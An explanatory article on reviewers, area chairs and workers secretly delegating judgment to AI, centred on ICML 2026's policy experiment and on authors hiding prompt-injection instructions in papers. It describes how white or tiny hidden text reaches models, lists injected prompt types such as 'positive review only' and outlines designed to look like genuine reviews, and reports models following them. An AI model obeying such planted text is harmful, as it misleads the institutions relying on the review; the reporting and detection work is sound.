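# Undisclosed use of AI by reviewers, graders and analysts, and the manipulation it makes possible

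## What is undisclosed AI delegation?

Undisclosed AI delegation occurs when someone an institution trusts to judge something has an AI model do part of the judging and does not tell the institution. The judge may be a scientist who reviews papers, a teacher who marks essays or an analyst who reads company reports. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The people being judged can exploit the practice by writing for the model as well as for the human, and the institution has no particular reason to check for this.

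A clear case came to light in March 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in its field. Several hundred reviewers who had been assigned to work without any LLM, and had agreed to do so, used one anyway. The review form asked each of them to affirm that they had followed the rule. The organisers caught them with a trap that is easy to avoid. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues concede in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who feed a paper's PDF to an LLM and paste the answer into their review. If the trap had missed them, the conference would have treated these reviews as the opinions of experts.

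### How a conference judges papers

In computer science, conferences publish full papers, and a place at a leading one can count for as much as a journal article. One such conference, ICML, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 three years earlier, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of that year's reviewing. Nearly 18,000 reviewers read about five papers each. They had four weeks to summarise each paper, set out its strengths and weaknesses, and score it from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors then replied, and the reviewers discussed the paper with an area chair, the senior committee member who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

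Area chairs also have heavy workloads. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, one area chair describes handling 16 papers, partly at weekends.

Many reviewers serve because they have to. Under what ICML calls reciprocal reviewing, one author of each submission must be nominated as a reviewer, and a reviewer who breaks the rules can have their own paper rejected. The work is unpaid. Nil Mamano, a computer scientist, adds in the APA Blog's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* that reviews are usually anonymous, that their depth is hard to assess, and that a paper full of dense proofs outside the reviewer's specialty can take hours just to understand. A chatbot can produce something that looks like a review in about a minute, and the area chair sees only the finished text.

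### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing an AI model any part of a judging task. A reviewer who asks ChatGPT to tidy the grammar of a finished review is delegating, as is one who asks it for the score. ICML used the word more narrowly in 2026. Its conservative policy allowed no LLM use, while its permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand papers and polish their own prose but barred "delegation of judgement and critique". The broader meaning is more useful when the concern is manipulation, because even light use can expose the model to the author's text.

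| Degree | What the reviewer asks for | Does the author's document reach the model? | ICML's permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Clearer wording for a review already written | Not necessarily | Allowed |
| Explaining | The meaning of a proof step, background, related work | Yes, if the reviewer uploads the paper | Allowed |
| Finding weaknesses | Strengths, faults, questions for the authors | Yes | Forbidden |
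| Writing the verdict | A complete review | Yes | Forbidden |

ICML sketched a routine in which the reviewer can ask the LLM questions while reading the paper, then writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses and an overall judgment without it, and returns to it only to polish the result. Reviewers were not allowed to ask the LLM for a summary. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that machine summaries conflicted with their aim of keeping human assessment at the centre. They also admit that they cannot realistically enforce parts of the policy and rely on reviewers' honesty.

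In practice the degrees overlap. Kim and colleagues found reviewers using LLMs to check technical correctness and to expand bullet points into full text, neither of which the permissive policy mentioned. Someone who asks whether a proof holds is asking for both an explanation and a judgment. One reviewer in their survey admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Uses vary similarly in fields far from computer science. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* surveyed researchers, 23 of whom said they had used such tools in peer review. Of these, 13 had polished their text, eight had turned bullet points into paragraphs, and two had started from a full draft that the model wrote from uploaded material.

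The finished review also doesn't show how much of the work was delegated. In February 2025, the writer of the newsletter *Ctrl. Alt. Tim* received a review with ChatGPT's own output still pasted in it, and concluded that AI had written the whole review. The post is titled "Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity", which is apparently the leftover line. A chatbot says this to someone who has supplied a draft. The reviewer may have written every criticism and delegated only the prose, or may have been asking the model to revise a review it had written itself.

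### Forbidden, undisclosed and unchecked use

Complaints about AI in reviewing tend to conflate breaking a rule, not disclosing the use of AI, and not checking its output. A reviewer can commit any one of these faults without the others.

Whether a use is forbidden depends on the venue. Kim and colleagues surveyed the rules of computer science conferences and some general science journals and found that they vary widely. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned reviewers from using LLMs at all in 2026. CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, allows help with language. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, also allowed help with concepts in 2025. For 2026, ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, ruled out no particular kind of help but required reviewers to disclose any use and held them responsible for the content. Using a chatbot to fix a paragraph's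 grammar therefore breaks CVPR's rules but not CHI's. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes having LLMs write whole reviews as "mostly forbidden - widely applied", a phrase that fits milder uses less well.

AI use is undisclosed if the institution does not know about it, whether or not its rules permit it. CHI, for example, lets reviewers polish their reviews with an LLM without mentioning it, so this use can be both permitted and undisclosed. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, and many used one, in some cases to merge the reviewers' opinions into the summary on which the decision is based.

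Use can also be open but unchecked, as when a reviewer declares the LLM and submits its output unread. The reverse seems common, since 83.7% of the LLM-using reviewers who answered Kim and colleagues' question said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. These volunteers were describing their own diligence, so the figure is probably too high. A reviewer can compare each sentence of a draft with the paper and delete what the model invented, but this comparison won't reveal a serious flaw that the model left out. Only a reviewer who has read the paper closely will notice the omission.

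### What each party knows

Any case of undisclosed delegation involves four parties: the author, the judge, the institution and the AI model.

The author knows everything in the document, including any text hidden from human readers, but can only guess whether a model will read it. At ICML, authors could insist on the conservative policy, but they could not see which policy a reviewer had preferred or received, or whether the reviewer followed it. The judge knows that a model was used and roughly what it contributed, but normally doesn't know about any hidden text in the file. The institution, including the area chair acting for it, has the document and the finished review but no record of how the review was produced. The model has only the text in its input, which doesn't include the institution's rules unless someone adds them.

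To recognise a manipulated review, someone has to know both that the document contains text aimed at a model and that a model read it. The author knows about the text and the reviewer knows about the model, but neither has much reason to come forward. The institution can search the files itself, and ICML told its reviewers that it would run detectors to do this. Such a search can find suspicious papers, but it does not show which reviews a model wrote.

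### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that an AI model reading the document treats it as an instruction. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, calls this form indirect because the attacker reaches the model only through material that someone else gives it.

Suppose a reviewer uploads a PDF and types a request for a review. The software extracts the text from the file and joins it to the request, so the model receives a single sequence of text. If the author has put a sentence in white letters on a white page, the reviewer can't see it. Extraction usually discards the colour, so the model receives the sentence as if it were any other line of the manuscript. If the sentence is "recommend acceptance", the model has to identify it as part of the manuscript being assessed and the reviewer's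 words as the task.

Ordinary software can be built to keep data separate from instructions. A database, for example, can treat a customer's entry purely as data and never run it as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove this weakness.

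Developers try to add the separation afterwards. They label each stretch of text, for example as the user's request or as outside material, and train models to give those labels different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which role a passage registers as. They found that wording had more influence than labels. A passage phrased like a user's request registered mostly as one even when it was labelled as outside material.

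Training has made the attack harder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of attacks placed in outside content that the model was processing for someone, which is the reviewer's situation. The tests involved AI agents carrying out tasks, so the 3.77% figure does not carry over to paper reviews, but the gap between the two routes is consistent with models having trouble telling sources apart. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security foundation OWASP advises developers to assume that the boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model can do when it does. A reviewer using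 a chatbot on their own has no developer to set such limits.

### Secrecy or delegation?

Some authors have already hidden such instructions in their papers. People who want to stop the practice disagree about what makes it possible.

One view is that an author gets away with addressing the model because the reviewer's use of it is secret, so everyone who later relies on the review takes it for a person's judgment. An area chair who knew that an LLM had written the review could discount it or ask for another reader, and a reviewer who had to disclose using the LLM might take more care with it. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) argues for a mandatory box where reviewers declare AI assistance, saying that disclosure keeps a human accountable for the review. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the ICML affair, argues that peer review breaks "when judgment is no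 longer traceable".

The rival view is that delegation itself makes manipulation possible, since the model reads the same text whether or not the reviewer discloses using it. David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. The employer in that example chose the system and knows it is running, but the hidden line still works. Disclosure could even help an attacker, who would know that a model will read the document and could test hidden instructions on the model the institution has announced.

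Lin gives some support to each side. Lin points out that hidden prompts would have no effect if reviewers and editorial systems avoided LLMs, and that the danger extends to plagiarism checkers and literature summaries, which are hardly secret. But Lin's remedy is controlled use of LLMs in formal review, which makes sense only if known use is easier to defend than hidden use.

The disagreement is about what disclosure would change on its own. If secrecy causes manipulated verdicts, a disclosure duty (a rule requiring people to state whether and how they used AI) should reduce their number even if reviewers keep using the same chatbots in the same way. If delegation is the cause, the duty should achieve little until someone also restricts what the model reads or decides. The two causes are hard to separate because an institution that brings AI use into the open often adds safeguards at the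 same time, such as screening the files or keeping a record of the model's output. Some of those safeguards don't require openness. ICML, for example, planned to scan every paper for hidden prompts without knowing which of its reviewers would use an LLM.

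## How common is hidden AI use in peer review and at work?

Nobody watches reviewers work, so researchers estimate hidden AI use indirectly. They can ask reviewers, plant a trap in the papers, or run the reviews through an AI-text detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a text. At ICML 2026 they used all three methods. Estimates under the conservative policy, which allowed no LLM use, ranged from 1.5% to almost 48%. The organisers also took part in an experiment on whether the choice of policy affected which papers the conference accepted.

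### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026, it let authors and reviewers state a preference between a conservative policy, which kept the ban, and a permissive one, which allowed limited help. According to Kim and colleagues, authors required the conservative policy for 29.4% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Any of those authors who also reviewed had to be willing to do so without an LLM. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and about half would accept either.

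Because so many people were flexible, the researchers could randomise in two ways without overriding anyone's stated wishes. First, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth (1,686) to the conservative policy. Reviewers of those papers could not use an LLM, while the remaining 15,191 papers could have reviewers under either policy.

They also randomised the reviewers who would accept either policy and had only papers that allowed LLM use, assigning 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, they could compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

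The policy made almost no difference to a paper's scores or its chance of acceptance. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that the researchers moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of those left under the permissive one. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on the six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident under both policies. When two reviewers judged the same paper under different policies, the one under the permissive policy scored it 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.067 points lower to 0.071 points higher.

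Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy, by about 7% in the comparison of papers and 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher for quality, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and the comparison of reviewers showed no difference in quality. The area chairs may have just liked longer reviews. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

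These results don't rule out that LLMs influence reviewers. The experiment measured the effect of giving reviewers one rule or the other, and many reviewers broke the rule they were given. The experiment is also a poor test for manipulation, because it averaged over thousands of ordinary papers. If hidden instructions had raised the scores of 100 of the 15,191 permissive-policy papers by one point each, the group's average would have risen by less than 0.01.

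### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, about two months after the decisions, the organisers sent reviewers and area chairs an anonymous survey, and 1,486 people completed it. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the conservative policy, which forbade LLM use, 165 (22.5%) had used an LLM without disclosing it.

Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM. Most of the uses they described were allowed, but 155 of 425 reviewers (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. Nearly a quarter had used the model to brainstorm feedback or questions for the authors, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The 36.5% figure is based on a literal reading of the policy and leaves out grey areas such as having the model check a paper's technical correctness, which 40.7% of reviewers under this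 policy had done.

Some breaches were unintentional. Almost 10% of the reviewers who answered said they were unsure which policy they had worked under, although some may have known at the time and forgotten by July, or preferred not to say.

Area chairs had no guidance on whether they could use LLMs. Of the 160 who took part, 75 (46.9%) had used one. Among those who described their use, most had polished their writing or combined the reviewers' opinions, but 8.3% had used the model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses and 5.6% to draft part of the summary that accompanies their recommendation. Among the area chairs who explained why they had not used an LLM, 30.5% gave reasons to do with policy, such as not knowing whether it was permitted. LLMs can therefore shape both a review and the area chair's account of it before a decision is made on the paper, without the reviewer or the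 area chair knowing that the other used one.

In the survey, 527 reviewers who used LLMs also answered in their own words whether any of their use might have been inappropriate. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use mostly blamed their workload, a lack of time, and uncertainty about where acceptable help ended. Some said that feeling overwhelmed had led them to "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended". One no longer felt that the review was completely their own. Workload is a plausible explanation, although people have an interest in blaming it for their own lapses. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said the model had saved them time, while 12.5% said it had made the work take longer.

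The ban had some effect, since 61.7% of the 609 non-users who gave a reason mentioned complying with it. About a fifth said they wanted to protect their independent judgment or their responsibility for the review, and a similar share distrusted the models. A few worried about how the practice would affect authors, including one who foresaw papers written by LLMs to get past LLM reviewers.

### Three estimates for one conference

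Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It classified 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers and 37.0% of those of permissive-policy papers as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. The organisers' trap was a watermark, a hidden instruction in the PDF that makes an AI-written review contain chosen phrases. The three methods gave very different rates.

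| Method | What it counts | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Reviews containing the chosen phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers reporting any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Detector | Reviews not classified as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% |

All three rates estimate forbidden use under the conservative policy, but under the permissive policy they mix allowed and forbidden use, because neither the watermark nor the detector can distinguish reviewers who used AI to polish their writing from those who used it to judge the paper.

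The watermark misses many uses of AI. If a reviewer pastes only rough notes into ChatGPT and asks for clean paragraphs, the hidden instruction never reaches the model. Since false alarms are extremely rare, 1.5% is best treated as a minimum.

The survey probably underestimates forbidden use too. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered it, and those who had won the conference's top award for reviewing made up 41% of the respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for this raised the result only from 22.5% to 23.3%, but weighting can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the invitation or lied. The organisers also excluded the reviewers they had already caught. However, the survey can overstate the number of affected reviews, because someone who used an LLM on one of five papers counts the same as someone who used it on all five.

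Detectors can undercount or overcount AI use. They miss any use that leaves no trace in the wording, such as asking a chatbot to explain a theorem, and they can count a review as partly AI-written when the reviewer used AI only to correct the English. ICML's conservative policy made an exception for people who used an LLM inadvertently through an ordinary grammar checker or web search, so some of the reviews that Pangram labelled as mixed may have broken no rule. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows for certain how reviewers wrote the reviews at real conferences, so researchers have no way to check the detector's results.

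In the table, more reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to using an LLM than the detector's results suggest, as one would expect if much of the use left no trace. But under the conservative policy, the detector's rate is about double the survey's. False alarms alone could explain this only if the detector misclassified roughly a third of the reviews by people who used no LLM. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports about one false alarm in 1,000 when a newer model from the same company classified reviews from 2022. Grammar checkers may account for some of the difference. The more likely explanation for most of it is that reviewers who had broken a ban were less willing to admit using an LLM, or to answer the survey at all, than those who were allowed to use one.

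Even some reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy seem not to have followed it, since the detector classified only 59.0% of their reviews as human-written. The share was 47.4% for flexible reviewers under the conservative policy, 37.0% for flexible reviewers under the permissive policy, and 29.0% for reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy. People's preferences affect how much they use LLMs, but so does the rule. Among reviewers whose policy was chosen at random, the share was 48.2% under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one.

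The experiment's limit on how much LLM use affects scores also depends on which measure of use is right. By the detector's count, the policy changed about 13 in 100 reviews. If its whole effect on scores came through those reviews, the confidence interval allows for LLM use moving each score by about half a point in either direction, which could decide a borderline case. If the survey is closer to the truth, the policy changed the behaviour of about 69 in 100 reviewers, and the same interval limits the average effect to about a tenth of a point.

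### Other conferences and journals

ICLR publishes all its reviews, so outsiders can analyse them. Pangram sells a tool that detects AI-generated text, and Emi, writing for the company, ran it on every review for the 2026 conference. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving AI to some degree, even if only for light editing.

Neither figure measures the rate of forbidden or undisclosed use. Whether AI use broke ICLR's rule depended on disclosure, and a detector that analyses only a review's wording can't establish whether the reviewer told the organisers about it. Emi argues that the fully generated reviews probably broke the conference's code of ethics anyway, because the reviewers presented a model's opinion as their own and may have breached confidentiality.

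ICLR's organisers took a narrower approach. They announced that they would use detectors to find suspicious reviews, have senior committee members check them, and penalise reviewers whose reviews contained false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. A reviewer who submitted a competent AI-written review without disclosing it was unlikely to be penalised under this procedure.

Emi also found that the more AI text a review contained, the higher its score, and concluded that reviewers were delegating the judgment as well as the writing. That may be true of some reviewers, but in the ICML experiment, the policy that led to more AI-written text did not lead to higher scores. Reviewers who choose to rely heavily on an LLM may already be more lenient, or may be short of time and reluctant to argue for rejection. A comparison of reviews can't separate these habits from the model's influence.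 However, the permissive policy at ICML may mainly have encouraged polishing, which would leave scores unchanged even if fully generated reviews are too generous.

A second detector gives similar numbers. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and on reviews they generated with a DeepSeek model, then applied it to about 2,000 ICLR reviews from each later year. It classified 0.1% as AI-generated in 2022, none in 2023, 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the rate rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although the 2025 figure is based on only 406 reviews.

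Shen and Wang's last set of reviews comes from the ICLR edition before the one Emi analysed, so the closeness of the 20% and 21% figures is weaker evidence than the near-zero rates for 2022 and 2023. Those rates show that the classifier seldom mistakes ordinary reviews for AI text, though it may miss reviews written with other models. Shen and Wang think their figures reflect AI-written reviews that people barely edited, and probably understate AI assistance overall.

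Older estimates vary with what researchers count. In 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. For ICLR 2024, they estimated 10.6% of sentences. For the same conference, an analysis cited by Demetrio and colleagues found possible AI assistance in about 15% of reviews, while Shen and Wang classified 7.3% of reviews as AI-generated. These rates could all be roughly correct, because a reviewer can use an LLM for a few sentences and write the rest.

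Surveys outside the machine learning conferences mostly measure any use of AI. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reports in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. That figure doesn't separate allowed from forbidden use or open from hidden use. Frontiers wants reviewers to make fuller use of AI under clearer rules. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), 77% of the Chinese researchers surveyed had used AI in peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. A journal's rate may therefore depend heavily on where it finds its reviewers.

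Physicists report less use. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 113 of 348 researchers in the physical sciences (32%) said they had used AI to help with peer review. Of those 113, 73 had used it to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review and 46 to digest or summarise the article. Only six had uploaded a whole article and asked for a review. IOP Publishing notes that many publishers forbid writing or augmenting reviews with AI, so some of this use broke the rules, but the survey did not compare each person's use with the journal's policy. Of those who answered, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their own paper, and 42% if a reviewer used it to augment one.

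Software engineering reviewers report the lowest rates of serious delegation to LLMs. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers, of whom 70 did not use LLMs. Another 39 used them to improve the presentation of their reviews and 22 to make the reviews more polite, with some doing both. Eleven had a model summarise the paper, four had it list the paper's main problems, and one had it draft a full review to refine by hand.

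Most publishers forbid reviewers from giving confidential manuscripts to public AI services. Only six respondents ran a model on their own equipment, so some of those who used a model to read the manuscript probably broke such a rule. The survey did not establish whether they told anyone.

The respondents were mostly tenured academics in Europe and North America who had chosen to answer a questionnaire about the state of peer review, and Bogner and Verdecchia suspect that the real use of AI is both more frequent and more questionable. Their data lend this some support, since twenty respondents named AI-generated reviews as a frequent problem with other people's reviewing, while only one admitted to having a model draft a review. Several people can see the same bad review, and some will have guessed wrong about its origin, but people may also be readier to report AI use in others than in themselves.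 The survey also supports the explanation that ICML's reviewers gave, since 110 of the 120 respondents chose a high workload and competing priorities as an obstacle to better reviews.

### AI use at work

Workplace surveys are larger, and some include direct questions about concealment. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Only respondents with jobs received the questions about work, and they numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

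In that survey, 57% of employees admitted that they had presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI. This figure includes people who rarely did either. Around 40% did at least one of these things sometimes or more often. The researchers warn that even anonymous respondents may have played down their behaviour.

Almost half of the employees who used AI had done so in ways that broke their employer's rules, for instance by uploading company information to a public chatbot. 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Only two in five said their employer had any policy on generative AI, so some of those who hid their use were probably not breaking any rule.

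Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% had broken the rules, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG take this as a sign that bans may not work. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because any use violates a ban, while employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. Employers may also impose bans because their staff are already using AI carelessly. The ICML experiment, which avoids both problems, assigned policies at random and found that the stricter one reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI, though by only about 13 percentage points.

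More recent figures come from surveys by software companies. WalkMe, which sells tools for getting staff to use software, surveyed 2,037 working adults in the United States in 2026. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. This is undisclosed use, whether or not the employer forbids it. The drop could mean that more people now mention the AI, but WalkMe attributes it to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. Someone who no longer thinks of a chatbot's draft as anyone else's work may answer "no" without having changed their behaviour.

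Other surveys have different rates because their questions differ. Braun (2025), in *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*, reports that nearly a third of workers kept their AI use secret from their employer, which is again a measure of undisclosed use. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office professionals had done work with AI tools they thought were not permitted. That is a measure of use that people believed to be forbidden, and some of their managers may have known about it.

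The main contrary evidence is Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, which reports that roughly three in four American knowledge workers are open about their AI use with their manager and peers. This conflicts less with the other surveys than it seems to, because about a quarter are not open, and people can be open about using AI in general without disclosing it on a particular piece of work. An analyst's colleagues may all know that the analyst uses ChatGPT, but they can't tell whether it wrote the recommendation in this week's report.

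None of these workplace surveys separates out people whose job is to judge. Their questions cover emails, code and presentations as well as assessments, so the 57% in the Melbourne study does not estimate how many examiners or analysts delegate their verdicts to AI. The best available figures for peer reviewers are still those from ICML, where at least a fifth of the respondents under a complete ban had broken it.

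## How can an outsider exploit a reviewer's hidden AI use?

An author who hides instructions for an AI model in a paper profits only if five things happen:

1. A reviewer delegates part of the review to an LLM.
2. The planted text reaches the model.
3. The text sways the model's answer.
4. The reviewer passes the swayed answer on to the institution.
5. The institution doesn't notice.

If any link in this chain breaks, the attack fails. The author usually can't tell which link broke, or even whether the attack worked.

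### What can break the chain

Authors have little control over whether a reviewer delegates the review to an AI, but published surveys give them a rough idea of how likely it is. At a journal, they may be able to judge this better, since the same reviewers often read the revised manuscript. If a first-round review sounds like ChatGPT, the author can plant an instruction for the AI in the revision.

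The attack works only if the reviewer uploads the paper, rather than just asking for help with rough notes. Even then, whether the LLM reads the hidden text depends on the software. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the success of ICML's own hidden instructions may have varied with how each LLM read the file. For example, a program that works from an image of the page may miss white letters that a program extracting the text would catch. Some reviewers also find the text themselves. A NeurIPS reviewer quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden prompts visible.

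Authors can influence a reviewer's LLM through their replies to reviews as well as through the paper. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 15.3% of reviewers under the permissive policy had used an LLM to understand, evaluate or respond to such replies.

A model may not follow a hidden instruction even when it receives one, depending partly on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin explicitly asked a chatbot for criticism, hidden prompts made no difference to its output. But Lin also cites experiments in which planted text almost entirely controlled the review.

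For the manipulation to work, the reviewer must then use the model's answer. According to earlier research that Lin summarises, AI-assisted reviews tend to be submitted close to the deadline by reviewers who are less confident and engage less with the authors' replies. These reviewers are probably the least likely to notice that a model's assessment is too favourable.

Finally, the institution has to miss the manipulation. It can search the file for hidden text, and an area chair can compare the review with the others. A glowing review beside three critical ones would stand out, but reviewers disagree often enough that it wouldn't prove manipulation. Area chairs may also give the paper to an LLM themselves. Of the 72 area chairs who described their LLM use to Kim and colleagues, 16.7% had used a model to understand papers. If they uploaded the PDF, their model also received any instructions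 hidden in it.

Secrecy mostly affects whether the institution notices, though it may also affect how carefully the reviewer checks the output before passing it on. It has a mixed effect on delegation, because it lets reviewers use AI despite a ban but also keeps authors from knowing which reviewers do. It doesn't directly affect whether the text reaches the model or sways it.

### The preprints of July 2025

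People were hiding text for LLMs to read well before anyone found it in research papers. Lin traces the idea's prominence to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the trend in peer review may have started with a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia. He suggested that authors who received harsh reviews from LLMs could hide "some extra guidance for the LLM" in their papers.

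In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 arXiv preprints, papers that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian magazine reports that *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which probably explains most of the difference.

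Lin also found 18, by searching for typical phrases, and sorted the prompts into four types.

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only, in two cases with an explicit order to leave out anything negative |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with the reasons supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Praise without criticism, and a recommendation to accept |
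| Detailed outline | 3 | A plan for the whole review, listing strengths to stress and trivial weaknesses to mention |

The detailed outline is probably the most dangerous type when the reviewer reads the output before submitting it. A review with no criticism looks odd, but one that criticizes the formatting of a few figures could pass for the work of a satisfied expert. The shorter prompts seem to have been written with only the model in mind, whereas the outline is also designed for the people who will read the model's answer.

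All but one of the 18 prompts appear word for word in at least one other paper, and seven papers contain the same short instruction. Lin concludes that authors probably copied from each other. One author told Nil Mamano, who wrote about the practice on the APA Blog, that the idea came from a post on X.

The count of eighteen is a minimum, because authors can plant a prompt in the version they submit for review and leave it out of the public one, and outsiders can't search most conferences' submissions. Mamano presumes that the authors in the known cases forgot to remove their prompts before uploading. The server encourages authors to upload the source files for their PDFs and keeps every earlier version, so anyone can still find a prompt after its author deletes it.

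This may be one reason Lin found no prompts on four other preprint servers or in published papers. Lin suggests instead that the tactic was new and had not spread beyond where it began, or that it depended on the technical knowledge or culture of computer science.

The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* quotes an associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, who called the commands inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. The university called such acts unacceptable and promised guidelines on the use of AI. Other authors withdrew papers from conferences or asked the server to remove them.

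One of the prompts was in a paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore. In The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025), Toh Keng Hoe of the Singapore Computer Society points out that such prompts harm the authors themselves, who need negative comments to improve their research. Some authors, however, defended using them.

### Two discoveries in 2026

In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper containing an AI prompt, by five authors based at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026) reports in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that the prompt told an AI reviewer to write a positive review immediately and avoid anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation.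 On 19 November, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies.

The authors confirmed to the publisher that they had inserted the prompt into a revised version of the manuscript, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). They had put it in the data-availability statement, in white one-point type. They may have added it at that stage because they had seen the first reviews and suspected that an LLM had written one of them, but they may have had another reason.

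Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers they are assigned, authors who game an increasingly ruthless system, and publishers who automate critical steps such as the final copy-edit. The journal missed the prompt during revision, acceptance and production, but that doesn't mean the prompt worked. It isn't clear whether any reviewer gave the revision to an LLM, and the journal might have accepted the paper anyway.

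At about the same time, Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates problems in published research, found a prompt in a different paper, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes. Out of curiosity, he searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases and came across a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found nothing in July 2025. He then searched the PDF for "Ignore" and found an instruction to give a "balanced but ultimately good review" inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

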